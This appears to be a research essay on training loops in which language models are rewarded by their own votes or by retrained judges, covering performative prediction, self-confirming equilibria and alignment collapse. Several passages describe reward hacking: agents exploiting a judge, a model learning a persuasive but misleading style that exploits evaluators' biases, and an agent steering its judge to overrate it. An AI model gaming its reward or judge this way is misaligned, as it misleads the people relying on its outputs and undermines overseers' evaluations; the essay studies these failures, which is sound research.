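He and colleagues also tried four rewards based on the model's confidence, which failed in different ways. With one, called self-certainty, performance declined about as slowly as it did with voting. Rewarding the probability of the whole response produced shorter and shorter answers, because each extra word lowers that probability. The other two rewarded low uncertainty about the next word and produced repetitive text, because repeated phrases are easy to predict.

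Other designs base the reward on the reasoning as well as the answer. In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) reward responses whose intermediate steps already point towards their final answer. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way scored 51.2% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 51.8% when trained with the answer key. The reward still comes entirely from the model, so it relies on consistent reasoning being correct more often than inconsistent reasoning.

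He and colleagues call the eventual collapse inevitable, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. One of the models they tested, which had already learned from another model's worked solutions, kept the accuracy of its rewards above 80% for the whole run. In a similar model without that preparation, reward accuracy dropped to nearly zero by step 200. The prepared model might have collapsed later, but the run doesn't show it.

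The time to collapse varies widely between models, so He and colleagues propose using it to predict how much a model would gain from ordinary training with an answer key. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more. The test itself needs an answer key, although they describe it as needing no correct answers, because they define collapse as the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards are accurate, and the loop's own rewards are very high at that point.

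### Why the number of questions matters

The collapse depends on how many problems the model trains on. He et al. ran 600 updates on each of several training sets, which ranged from 32 to 16,384 problems. With 32 or 128 problems, training stayed stable. With 512 or more, the vote reward rose while true accuracy fell. They repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds. The model never collapsed with 32 problems and always did with 512. Training on the 40 problems from one competition set was also stable and improved accuracy on another set.

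In its purest form, collapse produces a model that gives the same answer to every question. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model could answer "0" to every mathematics problem and win every vote. This is a fixed point of the loop, with full reward on every question. Ding suggests why larger sets drift towards it.

In Ding's model, each question again has two possible answers, and its log-odds have two parts. One part is specific to that question. The other is shared by all questions, such as a general leaning towards short answers or a particular number, and λ measures how strongly it affects each question. With N questions, each gets only 1/N of the training, so its own part sharpens N times more slowly. Training on every question contributes to the shared part, so its growth doesn't slow down as N rises.

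While the questions are undecided, with their leading answers below about 79%, any small common push grows. Once they are decided, it fades. More questions mean a longer undecided period and more time for the common part to grow. Above a critical number of questions, roughly

N = ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

the common part takes over, and every question gets the same answer. Here δ is the size of the first random push, and G is larger for models that start out less confident. The formula fits the finding that models with more initial uncertainty collapse sooner.

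Ding also trained a small network in which the common part could be switched off. The network never collapsed with that part off, but collapse returned when Ding switched it back on. However, the theory's predictions for individual runs were right no more often than predicting collapse every time.

He et al. offer a simpler explanation, that a model can memorise answers to a few questions without changing much else. After 600 steps on 32 problems, their model had moved about half as far from its starting point as it had on 512. The two explanations are compatible, but Ding's also accounts for why the questions end up with the same answer.

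### Wrong votes can still help

Training on some questions can also improve a model's accuracy on others. He et al. picked 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps of training on them, none of the votes matched the answer key, and the model was becoming more certain of its wrong answers. Its accuracy on two sets of competition problems still rose.

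Wilson and colleagues explain how wrong votes can do so little harm. Each update adds up the contributions of a whole batch of questions, and they found that a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in its output. They looked at 76 questions in the first training batch of a 4-billion-parameter model where the majority answer was wrong. The update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them, because the other questions in the batch outweighed the wrong vote.

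The result therefore depends on whether the wrong votes push in a common direction. If they don't, they largely cancel out in a large batch, while the correct votes add up. Wilson and colleagues compared updates based on votes with updates based on the answer key in five models. On average, the two pointed in the same direction, within measurement error. The comparison was possible only on questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, which were 164 of 256 for their main model. It therefore leaves out questions on which every sample was wrong, although a vote can still push the model on those.

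This explanation fits the 32 hand-picked problems less well, because there were almost no correct votes to outweigh the wrong ones. Some of that gain may have come from learning to format answers as expected, which a vote for a wrong answer can reward just as well as a vote for a right one.

Wilson and colleagues then deliberately reversed some of the correct rewards. Reversing up to 30% of them at random preserved the direction of the update, but it was destroyed when they reversed the same share by a fixed rule that targeted the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones. Rewards from a learned reward model also did measurably worse than the correct rewards, because such a model favours the same kinds of response on every question.

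Their result describes single updates, and small differences build up over a run. During vote training, wrong majority answers on held-out questions did switch to correct ones, at about three times the rate that resampling alone would produce. But training with the answer key still ended with more accurate majorities. Votes are a good substitute for the answer key as long as a model's mistakes are scattered. If the model has learned a common misconception from its training text, the wrong votes on all the questions that involve it push the updates in the same direction, and a larger batch doesn't average them out.

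## How can a loop be stable and still be far from the best outcome?

When a model votes on its own answers, its rewards come directly from its own probabilities. If developers instead use a separate judge and retrain it every round, the agent influences its rewards less directly, through the judge's training data. Such a loop can settle where the agent scores far lower than it could have, even by the judge's standard.

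The mathematics of this comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), which studies models whose predictions change the data they later train on. Suppose a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default on a loan and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the bank retrains its model on the outcomes, the model learns partly from the effects of its own earlier predictions.

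### Stable models and optimal models

Write θ for the numbers that training adjusts in a model, and D(θ) for the data that come about once people use that model. A loss function measures how badly the model does on each example, so lower is better. Let Risk(θ, θ′) be the average loss of model θ on D(θ′), the data that model θ′ brings about. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on its own data:

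PR(θ) = Risk(θ, θ)

There are then two senses in which a model can be the best:

- A model θ_S is performatively stable if Risk(θ_S, θ_S) ≤ Risk(θ, θ_S) for every θ. No other model does better on the data that θ_S brings about, so retraining on those data returns θ_S.
- A model θ_O is performatively optimal if PR(θ_O) ≤ PR(θ) for every θ. No other model does better when each one faces the data it would itself bring about.

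In an agent–judge loop, θ can be the agent, the adapted judge's scores can be the data, and the negative of the reward can be the loss. A stable agent earns the highest reward possible from the judge it has produced. To find the optimal agent, we would have to know which judge every other agent would produce.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between a stable forecast and the best one with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose the coin would land heads 70% of the time if the forecast were 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast adds a fifth of a point to the true chance. Retraining moves the forecast from 50% to 70%, 74%, 74.8% and on towards 75%, where it matches the true chance. But a forecast of about 83% has a lower average squared error, 0.183 compared with 0.188. It overstates the true chance, which rises to only 77%, but the coin becomes predictable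 enough to lower the average error overall.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, describe two ways to lower the risk. Learning fits the model to the data as they are, and steering changes the data so that a lower loss is possible. Retraining involves only learning, while choosing the 83% forecast also involves steering.

### Why retraining settles

Retraining replaces the current model θₖ with the model θₖ₊₁ that has the lowest loss on D(θₖ). Perdomo and colleagues prove that this converges if three constants are in the right proportion. (They are unrelated to the β and γ of earlier sections.)

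- ε, the sensitivity, measures how strongly the data respond to the model. If θ moves by a distance of 1, the data move by at most ε. The distance between two sets of data is the average distance we would have to move the examples to turn one set into the other.
- β, the smoothness, measures how strongly the data pull on the model. If an example moves by 1, the slope of the loss with respect to θ changes by at most β.
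- γ, the strong convexity, measures how firmly the loss holds the model in place. The slope rises by at least γ for every unit that θ moves.

If we move θ by 1, the data move by at most ε, so the slope at the model that used to be best changes by at most εβ. The new best model is then at most εβ/γ away from the old one. So if ε < γ/β, retraining is a contraction. It has exactly one stable point, and after k rounds

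‖θₖ − θ_S‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵏ · ‖θ₀ − θ_S‖

Without a limit on how sensitive outcomes are to predictions, retraining may have no stable point to converge to. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. Retraining then makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

They also prove a second theorem, which seems to make stability a good substitute for optimality:

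‖θ_O − θ_S‖ ≤ 2Lε/γ

Here L is the most that the loss on an example can change when the example moves by 1. If the model hardly changes the data, ε is small, and every stable model is close to every optimal one.

### A loop that converges to the worst model

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, constructed a problem that meets the conditions for convergence, but where the loop converges to the worst model of all. In its simplest form, the model is a single number θ, which we can limit to the range from −10 to 10. Once people use the model, every example z equals εθ. The loss is

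ℓ(z; θ) = −βθz + (γ/2)θ²

so the model gains from pointing the same way as the data and pays for its own size. Let β and γ both be 1 and let ε be 0.8, which is below the limit of γ/β = 1.

When the current model is θₖ, every example equals 0.8θₖ, and retraining looks for the θ that minimises −0.8θₖθ + θ²/2. The slope of this expression is θ − 0.8θₖ, so the new model is 0.8θₖ. Each round shrinks θ by a fifth, and the loop converges to 0. But the performative risk is

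PR(θ) = −0.8θ² + 0.5θ² = −0.3θ²

which is highest at 0 and lowest at −10 and 10. Starting from the best model, the loop goes as follows:

| Round | θ | Loss after training, on the old data | Loss once the data respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | – | −30.0 |
| 1 | 8 | −32.0 | −19.2 |
| 2 | 6.4 | −20.5 | −12.3 |
| 3 | 5.12 | −13.1 | −7.9 |
| 10 | 1.07 | −0.6 | −0.3 |

In the first round, training lowers the loss from −30 to −32, and then the data change in response and the loss rises to −19.2. The same happens on a smaller scale in every later round. Anyone who kept these records would see that the loop was making things worse. Once θ settles at 0, however, z is also 0, and no other θ does better on such data. Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to an echo chamber, in which people hear their own ideas repeated and can't tell whether the ideas would hold up elsewhere.

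The distance theorem still holds in this example, but its bound is too loose to be useful. The loss changes by up to |θ| when an example moves by 1, so L is 10, and the theorem bounds the distance between the stable and optimal models by 2 × 10 × 0.8 = 16. They are 10 apart, and no model in the range is more than 10 from 0. A wider range wouldn't help, because L would grow with it. The theorem is useful only when both L and ε are small.

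We can also rewrite the loss to show why the proof of convergence misses the problem:

−θz + θ²/2 = ½(θ − z)² − ½z²

Within a round the data are fixed, so the last term is the same for every θ and has no effect on training. If we drop it, the loop takes the same steps to the same fixed point. But the performative risk becomes ½(θ − 0.8θ)² = 0.02θ², so the fixed point, θ = 0, is now the best model instead of the worst. This is the replace-the-utility argument again, except that here we changed only the loop's own training loss.

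In an example from Miller and colleagues, where the loop ends depends on ε, the strength of the feedback. At ε = 0.4, the performative risk is 0.1θ², and the loop converges to the best model. For any ε between 0.5 and 1, it converges to the worst. At ε = 1.2, above the limit for convergence, each round enlarges θ, so any start other than 0 runs to one end of the range and stays there. The ends are the best models, so the loop does better from these starts than it does between 0.5 and 1, where it meets the condition for convergence. More generally, Miller and colleagues prove that the performative risk is convex when ε is at most γ/(2β), half the limit for convergence, and a further condition holds on how the data from different models combine. A search that compares nearby models can then find the optimum.

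The example is artificial and doesn't show that real loops usually end badly. In a credit-scoring simulation or a chatbot's training run, a stable model might be close to optimal. To find out, we would need to know how the data respond to models that nobody has deployed. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), points out that developers can check whether a model is stable using only the data it brings about, but to check whether it is optimal, they must compare it with every other model, evaluating each on the data that it would bring about.

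### When the reward changes with the agent

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) extends these definitions to agents that choose actions for reward. Both the rewards and the effects of an action can depend on the agent's policy. A policy is stable if no other policy would earn more reward in the environment that the first one creates. It is optimal if no other policy would earn more when each is evaluated in the environment it creates itself.

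Their smallest example fits an agent–judge loop. Suppose an agent can answer in a formal or a casual style, and θ is the share of formal answers. After adapting to the agent, the judge gives formal answers 0.5 − 0.2θ and casual answers 0.5 + 0.2θ. Casual answers score higher whenever θ is above 0, so retraining makes the agent entirely casual. Both styles then score 0.5, and the loop can stay there because no policy does better against this judge. But if a quarter of the answers were formal and the judge had adapted to that mix, formal answers would score 0.45 and casual ones 0.55, for an average of 0.525. This is the highest average possible, but it isn't stable, because an agent facing that judge would score higher by dropping the formal answers.

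Mandal and colleagues prove that retraining converges if training includes a strong enough penalty for concentrating on a few actions. In the example, with a penalty of (λ/2)(θ² + (1 − θ)²), each round takes θ to 0.5 − 0.2θ/λ, which converges for any λ above 0.2. At λ = 0.25, the loop settles at 28% formal answers and an average score just below 0.525, which is close to the best outcome. However, their general theorem guarantees convergence only for λ above 4.8. At λ = 4.8, the agent ends up with 48% formal answers and an average score of 0.504, mostly because the penalty pushes it towards an even split. Choosing the better penalty requires knowing how the judge responds.

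In their experiments, one agent steered a figure across a grid while other agents could overrule its moves. Retraining settled when the penalty was strong and the other agents responded smoothly, but not when the penalty was weak or the responses were abrupt. The researchers measured how much the policy changed between rounds and, in one test, how it compared with the best policy for the current environment. Both measure stability, and neither would show that a different policy would have created a better environment.

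Wolf and colleagues apply the framework by treating the judge as θ. The data are then the responses of an agent trained against that judge, and the judge is stable if retraining leaves it unchanged. They conclude that a stable judge would not be over-optimised, because it is still the best one for the responses it brings about. This is true only in the sense that no other judge of the same kind would fit those responses better, and all of them could fit badly.

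The convergence theorem may not cover real training, because the agent's responses can jump even when the judge barely changes. If two responses score 0.50 and 0.51, a tiny change in the judge can reverse their order, and an agent that always picks the higher-scoring response then switches completely. There is therefore no general limit on how much the agent's responses can change for a given change in the judge. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) finds similar jumps when a language model's rewards change. Penalties for moving away from an earlier version of the agent soften the jumps, but how strong they must be for the theorem to apply is a separate question.

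Reaching the optimum requires a different kind of training. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) consider a judge that learns from true utility and derive the term that ordinary training omits. This "parameter-steering" term measures how the agent's responses will change the next judge. Miller and colleagues propose estimating how the data change in response to the model, then optimising against that estimate.

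*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gives the first efficient algorithm proven to reach the optimal policy in Mandal and colleagues' setting. The algorithm tries slightly different policies, lets the environment respond to each, and moves toward those that improve the result. In an agent–judge loop, each trial would mean retraining the judge. The proof also requires a penalty strong enough to outweigh the environment's response, and the resulting policy is optimal for the reward and the penalty combined. A strong penalty can pull the agent away from the highest reward, as the formal and casual answers show.

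### Stability has become easier to guarantee

Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that when εβ/γ rises above 1, where retraining is no longer sure to converge, finding even an approximately stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a general game. Nobody knows an efficient method for that problem. The difficulty begins barely above 1, and it remains when the loss is quadratic and the data respond linearly, so a better algorithm than retraining can't be expected to fix it.

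Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid the difficulty by keeping the models from all T rounds and picking one at random for each prediction. Such a mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture brings about.

Their theorem applies to any learner with no regret, meaning its average loss eventually gets at least as low as that of the best single model in hindsight, on the same data. Retraining on all the data so far has this property for strongly convex losses. If the total regret after T rounds is R, the mixture is within R/T of being stable, with no assumption about how the data respond. This holds because having no regret and being stable are almost the same condition, since both compare the learner's models with the alternatives on data that those models brought about.

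In the example where retraining alternates between 0 and 1, retraining on all the data so far makes the predictions approach one half. The mixture becomes stable there and, in this case, is also optimal. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) needs only a few deployments to find stable mixtures.

These results don't directly apply to language-model training, because the regret guarantees that Farina and Perdomo use are for convex losses or closely related ones, and the loss of a large neural network is not convex. But if a similar result did hold for an agent–judge loop, stability would be weaker evidence of a good outcome, because the learner could reach it whether the data responded to it in good ways or bad ones.

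In Miller and colleagues' example, the best and worst possible outcomes are both stable, so stability would tell us little about how good an outcome is. A mixture that always uses θ = 0 is stable and has the highest possible risk, 0. A mixture that uses 10 half the time and −10 half the time is also stable. It produces equal numbers of examples at 8 and −8, which average out to 0, so no single model can do better than a loss of 0 on them, while the mixture's own loss is −30, the lowest possible. Farina and Perdomo acknowledge that stable solutions can maximise the performative risk, and leave open which conditions would make stable and optimal solutions coincide.

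### The judge's best outcome and people's best outcome

Even if developers solved this problem and could always find the performatively optimal agent, they would only have the agent that scores highest when each agent faces its own adapted judge. Human utility, U, could still rank the agents differently.

Take two agents, A and B, with these made-up scores:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the judge adapted to A | 0.7 | 0.6 |
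| Score from the judge adapted to B | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Human utility, U | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Both agents are stable, because each scores higher than the other under its own judge. A loop that starts at A stays there. B is the performative optimum, because it scores 0.9 under its own judge, while A scores 0.7 under its own. But people would be much better off with A, which is worth 0.8 to them, than with B, which is worth 0.3.

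Moving from the stable agent A to the optimal agent B raises the score by 0.2 and lowers human utility by 0.5. So methods for finding the performative optimum, like Chen and Huang's, can make the outcome worse for people even when they work perfectly. If U were instead 0.3 for A and 0.8 for B, the same move would make the outcome better for people, and a loop stuck at A would miss that improvement.

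We can split the loss in utility into the errors of the two adapted judges. Write V(π) for the score that agent π gets from its own adapted judge. Then

U(A) − U(B) = [V(B) − U(B)] + [U(A) − V(A)] − [V(B) − V(A)]

In the example this is 0.6 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.5. Most of the harm comes from B's judge, which overrates B by 0.6. If V(π) were within some margin δ of U(π) for every agent, the performative optimum could score at most 2δ below the best agent on U. Assuming that the judge responds smoothly doesn't provide such a δ, because the judge could respond very smoothly and still overrate the same kind of answer.

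Research on performative prediction usually takes the loss as given, so this problem often stays in the background, but the coin example already shows it. The 83% forecast is optimal because the squared error rewards a more predictable coin, while someone who simply wants to know the coin's chances is better served by the 75% forecast, which is accurate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner raise the same concern about digital platforms, which can lower their loss by pushing people's consumption towards whatever suits the platform's objectives. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately and efficiently, however the predictions influence them, but also shows that such predictions are often undesirable. A school that gave up on every student its model expected to fail could make those forecasts come true.

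Steering can also make an agent's judge less accurate. Gauthier and colleagues note that an agent that accounts for its effect on the judge is implicitly rewarded for responses that lead the judge to overrate them. In their setting, the judge's training still uses true utility in every round. Without that, an agent that plans ahead could raise its score just by making the judge more generous.

If the judge is frozen, every agent faces the same scores, so a stable agent is optimal by those scores. Any remaining shortfall must come from the scores themselves or from incomplete training. Incomplete training can't explain the shortfall in Leike and colleagues' Atari experiment, because the agent got worse at the game while getting better at what the judge rewarded. *The Policy Cliff* gives a similar account of experiments in which training on human preferences taught a language model to exploit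 its evaluators' biases. By this account, the model jumped to a persuasive but misleading style that was optimal for the training reward but not for the true one.

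## Can a judge trained on honest human feedback still confirm a poor policy?

Suppose people rate the agent's responses in every round, their ratings exactly equal human utility U, and the judge learns from them. This loop uses U, so the replace-the-utility argument doesn't apply. The loop can still settle on a poor policy, because the judge is trained only on ratings of responses the agent writes.

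Economists worked out the general form of this problem for games. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) describes a state of play in which each player does what is best given their beliefs about the other players, and those beliefs are right about everything that happens. The beliefs may still be wrong about what would follow a move that nobody makes, and the players don't discover the error because they never see that move's result.

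In an agent–judge loop, the judge's scores play the part of the beliefs. An agent and a judge are in a self-confirming equilibrium if two conditions hold:

- The agent writes only responses to which the judge gives its highest score.
- For every response that the agent writes, the judge's score equals U.

The judge's scores for all other responses can be anything, as long as they aren't higher.

### A response that nobody tries

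Take a request with two possible responses:

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Human utility, U | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Judge's score | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The agent writes A because A has the higher score. People rate it at 0.6, as the judge predicted, so retraining changes nothing in this round or any later one. People get a third less than they could have had, even though the judge has predicted every rating correctly.

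For the tenant who asks about a deposit, A might be a general explanation of the rules and B a question about where the tenant lives. If the starting model asked questions only to dodge requests, the first judge would have learned to give questions low scores.

If the judge had initially scored B above 0.6, the agent would have written B, people would have rated it 0.9, and the loop would have stayed there. The loop can settle on either outcome, depending on the judge's initial scores.

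If the judge overrates B instead, the error doesn't last. Suppose B is worth only 0.3 and the judge scores it at 0.9. The agent switches to B, people rate it at 0.3, the judge corrects its score, and the agent goes back to A. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, draw the same distinction for economic policy. A government that overrates a policy adopts it and sees the mistake in the results, but a government that underrates a policy never adopts it and so gets no evidence of its mistake.

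Retraining a judge on the agent's own responses tends to remove overrating but can leave underrating in place permanently. Reward hacking is a form of overrating, so retraining is a natural remedy for it.

### Where retraining the judge has helped

A frozen judge becomes less accurate as the agent trains. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) says this happens particularly among high-scoring responses, and that retraining the judge on new human labels is effective but expensive.

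The four-round experiments by Wolf and colleagues support this. Their agent had 410 million parameters, most of their judges had 70 million, and the simulated rater had 7 billion. In each round, the rater compared pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions. With the first judge, the rater's scores for the agent's responses collapsed once the agent had moved far from its starting point, and ended below zero. By the fourth round, agents that moved just as far still scored above zero.

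How much retraining helped depended on two choices:

- **Which labels the judge learned from.** Judges that learned from the labels of all rounds so far did better than judges that learned only from the latest round, or from a sample of the same size.
- **Where the agent started each round.** The most reliable choice was to go back to the original model and train it afresh against the new judge. Agents that carried on from the previous round often failed to recover from early reward hacking. In one such setup, the average quality never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, although the same way of choosing labels produced improvement in every round when the agent started afresh.

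Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to recover partly to a loss of variety. After long training, an agent writes much the same thing each time, so a better judge has little to select from.

Wang and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing in their survey that agents and judges that adapt to each other often stabilise their blind spots instead of fixing them. Wolf and colleagues' results suggest the opposite for overrated responses, at least when the ratings come from outside the loop. But we can't learn much from the experiments about underrated responses, because nobody knows the best score this agent could have reached. Gains that level off after three rounds could mean that the loop was close to either its best possible result or a self-confirming equilibrium.

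### When the judge can't represent what people want

In the two-response example, the judge could have scored both responses correctly because it had a separate score for each. A real judge computes all its scores from one set of parameters, and there may be no setting of those parameters that gets every score right.

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, extend the idea to players like this, whose possible beliefs don't include the truth. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, each player does what is best given their belief, and the belief is the one that best fits the data their own behaviour produces, out of all the beliefs they could hold. The measure of fit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of

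log (true probability of an outcome / probability the belief gives it)

over the outcomes a player sees. Actions that the player takes often count for more in this average, so a belief can be badly wrong about rare actions and still fit best. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the players' behaviour converges at all, it converges to a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

In one of their examples, a worker pays a progressive income tax but thinks everyone pays a flat rate. The worker estimates that rate from past tax bills and gets the average rate, which is lower than the rate on the next dollar earned. So the worker works more than is worthwhile, and new tax bills don't correct the mistake because the worker reads them the same way.

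### A judge that learns from true utility and goes wrong

Gauthier and colleagues prove that a loop with a very simple judge can go wrong in both ways at once. In their Proposition D.10, a response is a point y in a space with several dimensions, and human utility is a hill with its top at the best response, y*:

U(y) = U_max · exp(−τ‖y − y*‖²)

The judge is linear, so its score is w·y for some list of weights w. Leaving out a small term that shrinks the weights, each round has two steps:

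1. The agent chooses the y that maximises w·y − (β/2)‖y‖². The second term is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The solution is y = w/β.
2. People report U(y) exactly, and the judge moves its weights to reduce its error, from w to w + η(U(y) − w·y)y.

The judge's correction is a multiple of y, and y is a multiple of w, so the weights can grow or shrink but never change direction. The agent therefore stays on the line set by the judge's initial weights. If r is the agent's distance along this line, the judge scores its response βr², and the loop stops changing when βr² equals the true utility.

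As a made-up case, let β = 0.5, τ = 1 and U_max = 2. Suppose the line comes closest to y* at r = 1, where it misses by 0.5. The highest utility on the line is then 2e^(−0.25), or about 1.56. With η = 0.1 and a start at r = 0.5, the loop goes as follows:

| Round | r | Judge's score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 1.46 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.43 | 1.55 |
| 4 | 1.13 | 0.64 | 1.53 |
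| 5 | 1.33 | 0.89 | 1.39 |
| 6 | 1.47 | 1.08 | 1.25 |
| 8 | 1.53 | 1.17 | 1.18 |
| Limit | 1.53 | 1.17 | 1.17 |

Between rounds 3 and 4, the agent passes the best point on the line and keeps going. From round 3 onwards, the judge's error shrinks from 1.12 to zero while utility falls from 1.55 to 1.17. Someone monitoring the loop by checking the judge against fresh human ratings would see the judge become more accurate in each of those rounds.

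At the resting point the judge's score equals the true utility, so this is a self-confirming equilibrium. The judge's scores are wrong for responses that the agent no longer writes or never wrote. It scores both the best response on the line and y* at 0.77, but their true utilities are 1.56 and 2.

The drop from 2 to 1.56 has the same cause as the neglect of response B. The agent never leaves the line, so the judge never gets ratings for anything better to one side of it.

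The further loss from 1.56 to 1.17 comes from the judge's linear form, which treats an average as a rate of change, the same error the worker made with the tax bills. At the resting point, utility per unit of distance averages 0.77, so a linear judge predicts that a little more distance would add utility at that rate. Utility there is actually falling at a rate of 1.25. The linear form would cause a loss even if the starting judge pointed straight at y*, because the agent would overshoot and come to rest with a utility of about 1.44 instead of 2.

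The best response, y*, isn't even a resting point of this loop. If the agent wrote y* and the judge's weights matched, the judge would score it at about 0.63. People would honestly and accurately rate it 2, so the judge would raise its weights, and the agent would move past y* to a worse response.

The size of the overshoot depends on the penalty. The proposition assumes that the penalty is light enough that the agent is still moving outwards when it reaches the best point on the line. Setting β = 2 breaks this assumption, and the agent would stop slightly short of that point, at r = 0.88, with a utility of 1.53. That is close to the best utility on the line, but picking such a β takes luck or knowledge of U.

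### Larger judges and longer memories

A linear judge is an extreme case, so Gauthier and colleagues also tried small neural networks. They kept the hill-shaped utility, now with ten dimensions and a maximum of 10, and gave the judge two layers of 32 units. In each of 4,000 rounds, the agent took 15 training steps, and the judge then trained on the exact utilities of the 50 most recent responses, five of which were new. The agent first moved towards the best response, then drifted away from it, which Gauthier and colleagues call alignment collapse.

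They then varied the judge, repeating each setup with five random seeds. A judge with two layers of 256 units largely eliminated the collapse. Training the small judge on the last 500 responses instead of 50 didn't reliably help, but training it on every response since the start brought the agent close to the best response. Wolf and colleagues also found that judges do best with the labels from all rounds. The full record probably helps because, unlike the last 500 responses, it includes those from early in training, when the agent was heading towards the top of the hill.

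The collapse isn't inevitable when the judge learns from true utility. In this setting, a judge flexible enough to represent the hill mostly avoided the collapse, and so did a small judge that kept all its data. It is harder to say whether the judges of large language models are flexible enough to represent U, since nobody knows its shape.

### Correcting for the agent's effect on the judge

Gauthier and colleagues propose restoring the parameter-steering term that ordinary training omits, which they call foresighted policy optimization. In practice, this correction adjusts the score of each response by an estimate of how that score will change once the judge trains on it. In its simpler form, the adjusted score is

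score − γ · (score − U) · s

where s measures how strongly one example shifts its own score and γ sets the strength of the correction. If the judge overrates a response, the adjustment lowers its score, and if the judge underrates it, the adjustment raises it. In the example with two responses, if γ·s = 1, B's score rises from 0.3 to 0.9 and the agent switches to it. With this correction, the agent in the small-network experiment reached the best response.

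But the formula uses the utility of a response that nobody has rated yet. If developers knew that utility, they could reward the agent with it directly. Gauthier and colleagues therefore offer another version that replaces the unknown error with the change in the judge's score between its last two updates. This can help while the judge is still changing, but at a fixed point its scores stay the same. The adjustment is then zero for every response, and an agent that has settled on A stays there.

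They tested both versions on the language model Llama-3.2-1B. For each of 500 prompts, the agent wrote eight short answers, the judge picked one, and the agent trained to make that answer more likely. The judge then learned how a simulated rater compared the chosen answer with a reference answer. Afterwards, a larger model compared how the trained agents answered the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often answer with common misconceptions.

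| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction that uses true utility, against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Correction that estimates the error, against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The comparison that gave 63.2% favored the method, because the researchers computed that correction by asking the simulated rater about all eight candidate answers, while standard training used the rater's feedback on only the chosen one. The agent may have done better only because it had more information about true utility. The comparison that gave 54.6% is fairer. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a lead at least that large about 3% of the time. Each method had only one training run.

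It is also hard to say what the experiment shows about human feedback, because the rater was simulated. It was a frozen copy of the agent's starting model, and the "true utility" of an answer was the average log-probability this copy gave to each word or word fragment, apart from a constant and some clipping. That is close to the reward in the self-rewarding loop that Fu and colleagues analysed. This utility measures how predictable an answer is to the starting model, but the final comparison was about truthfulness. The published comparisons are also all between trained agents, so they don't show whether standard training made the model worse than it was at the start.

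### Can exploration find the better response?

In the example with two responses, the obvious fix is to have the agent try B occasionally. One trial would earn a rating of 0.9, and training on that rating would correct the judge's error. Exploration also kept correct answers available in the voting loops, but it helps more here because people's ratings can identify those answers, which nothing in the voting loops could do.

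Fudenberg and Levine agree that players can escape a bad self-confirming equilibrium by exploring enough. Whether they do depends on their patience. Each time the agent tries B, the judge's score is 0.3 lower, and the benefit comes only later, if the judge turns out to be wrong. A player who cares only about the present therefore never chooses B. Training that maximises the current judge's score also ignores later benefits, so any exploration has to come from randomness in the agent's responses or from something that developers add.

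Language models do sample their responses at random, so if an agent wrote B 1% of the time, people would soon see it. But they would seldom see a kind of response that the agent hardly ever writes. If one response in 100,000 is of a certain underrated kind, and raters see 2,000 responses per round, as in a setup like that of Wolf and colleagues, that kind would come up about once in 50 rounds. A single rating among thousands would barely change the judge.

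Because overrating corrects itself, developers could start the judge off with high scores for every kind of response it hasn't seen. The agent would try them all, and human ratings would bring down the scores that were too high. This works immediately when there are only two possible responses, but a language model would have to try an enormous number of bad ones, and people would have to rate each of them. Developers usually do the opposite and penalise the agent for moving away from its starting version. The penalty limits reward hacking by keeping the agent where the judge's scores are fairly accurate, but it also keeps the agent away from good responses that the starting model rarely writes.

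Exploration can also mislead if the agent changes only one thing at a time. In an example from Fudenberg and Levine, an international agency has two countries grant monopolies to foreign investors. Occasionally one country refuses, the investors all go to the other, and the country that refused gets nothing. The agency's data include many such refusals but never two at once, so its economists conclude that monopolies are worth a little over 3 per country and that refusing is worth 0. But if both countries refused together, the investors would have nowhere better to go, and each country's share would be worth 4.

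Agents that work in several steps could face the same problem. An agent that tries asking the tenant a question but ignores the reply will get a poor rating, even if asking and then using the reply would be the best policy. Fudenberg and Levine report a related result from their earlier work, in which patient players explore enough to correct false beliefs about the consequences of a single unusual move, but can keep false beliefs about what happens two or more such moves away.

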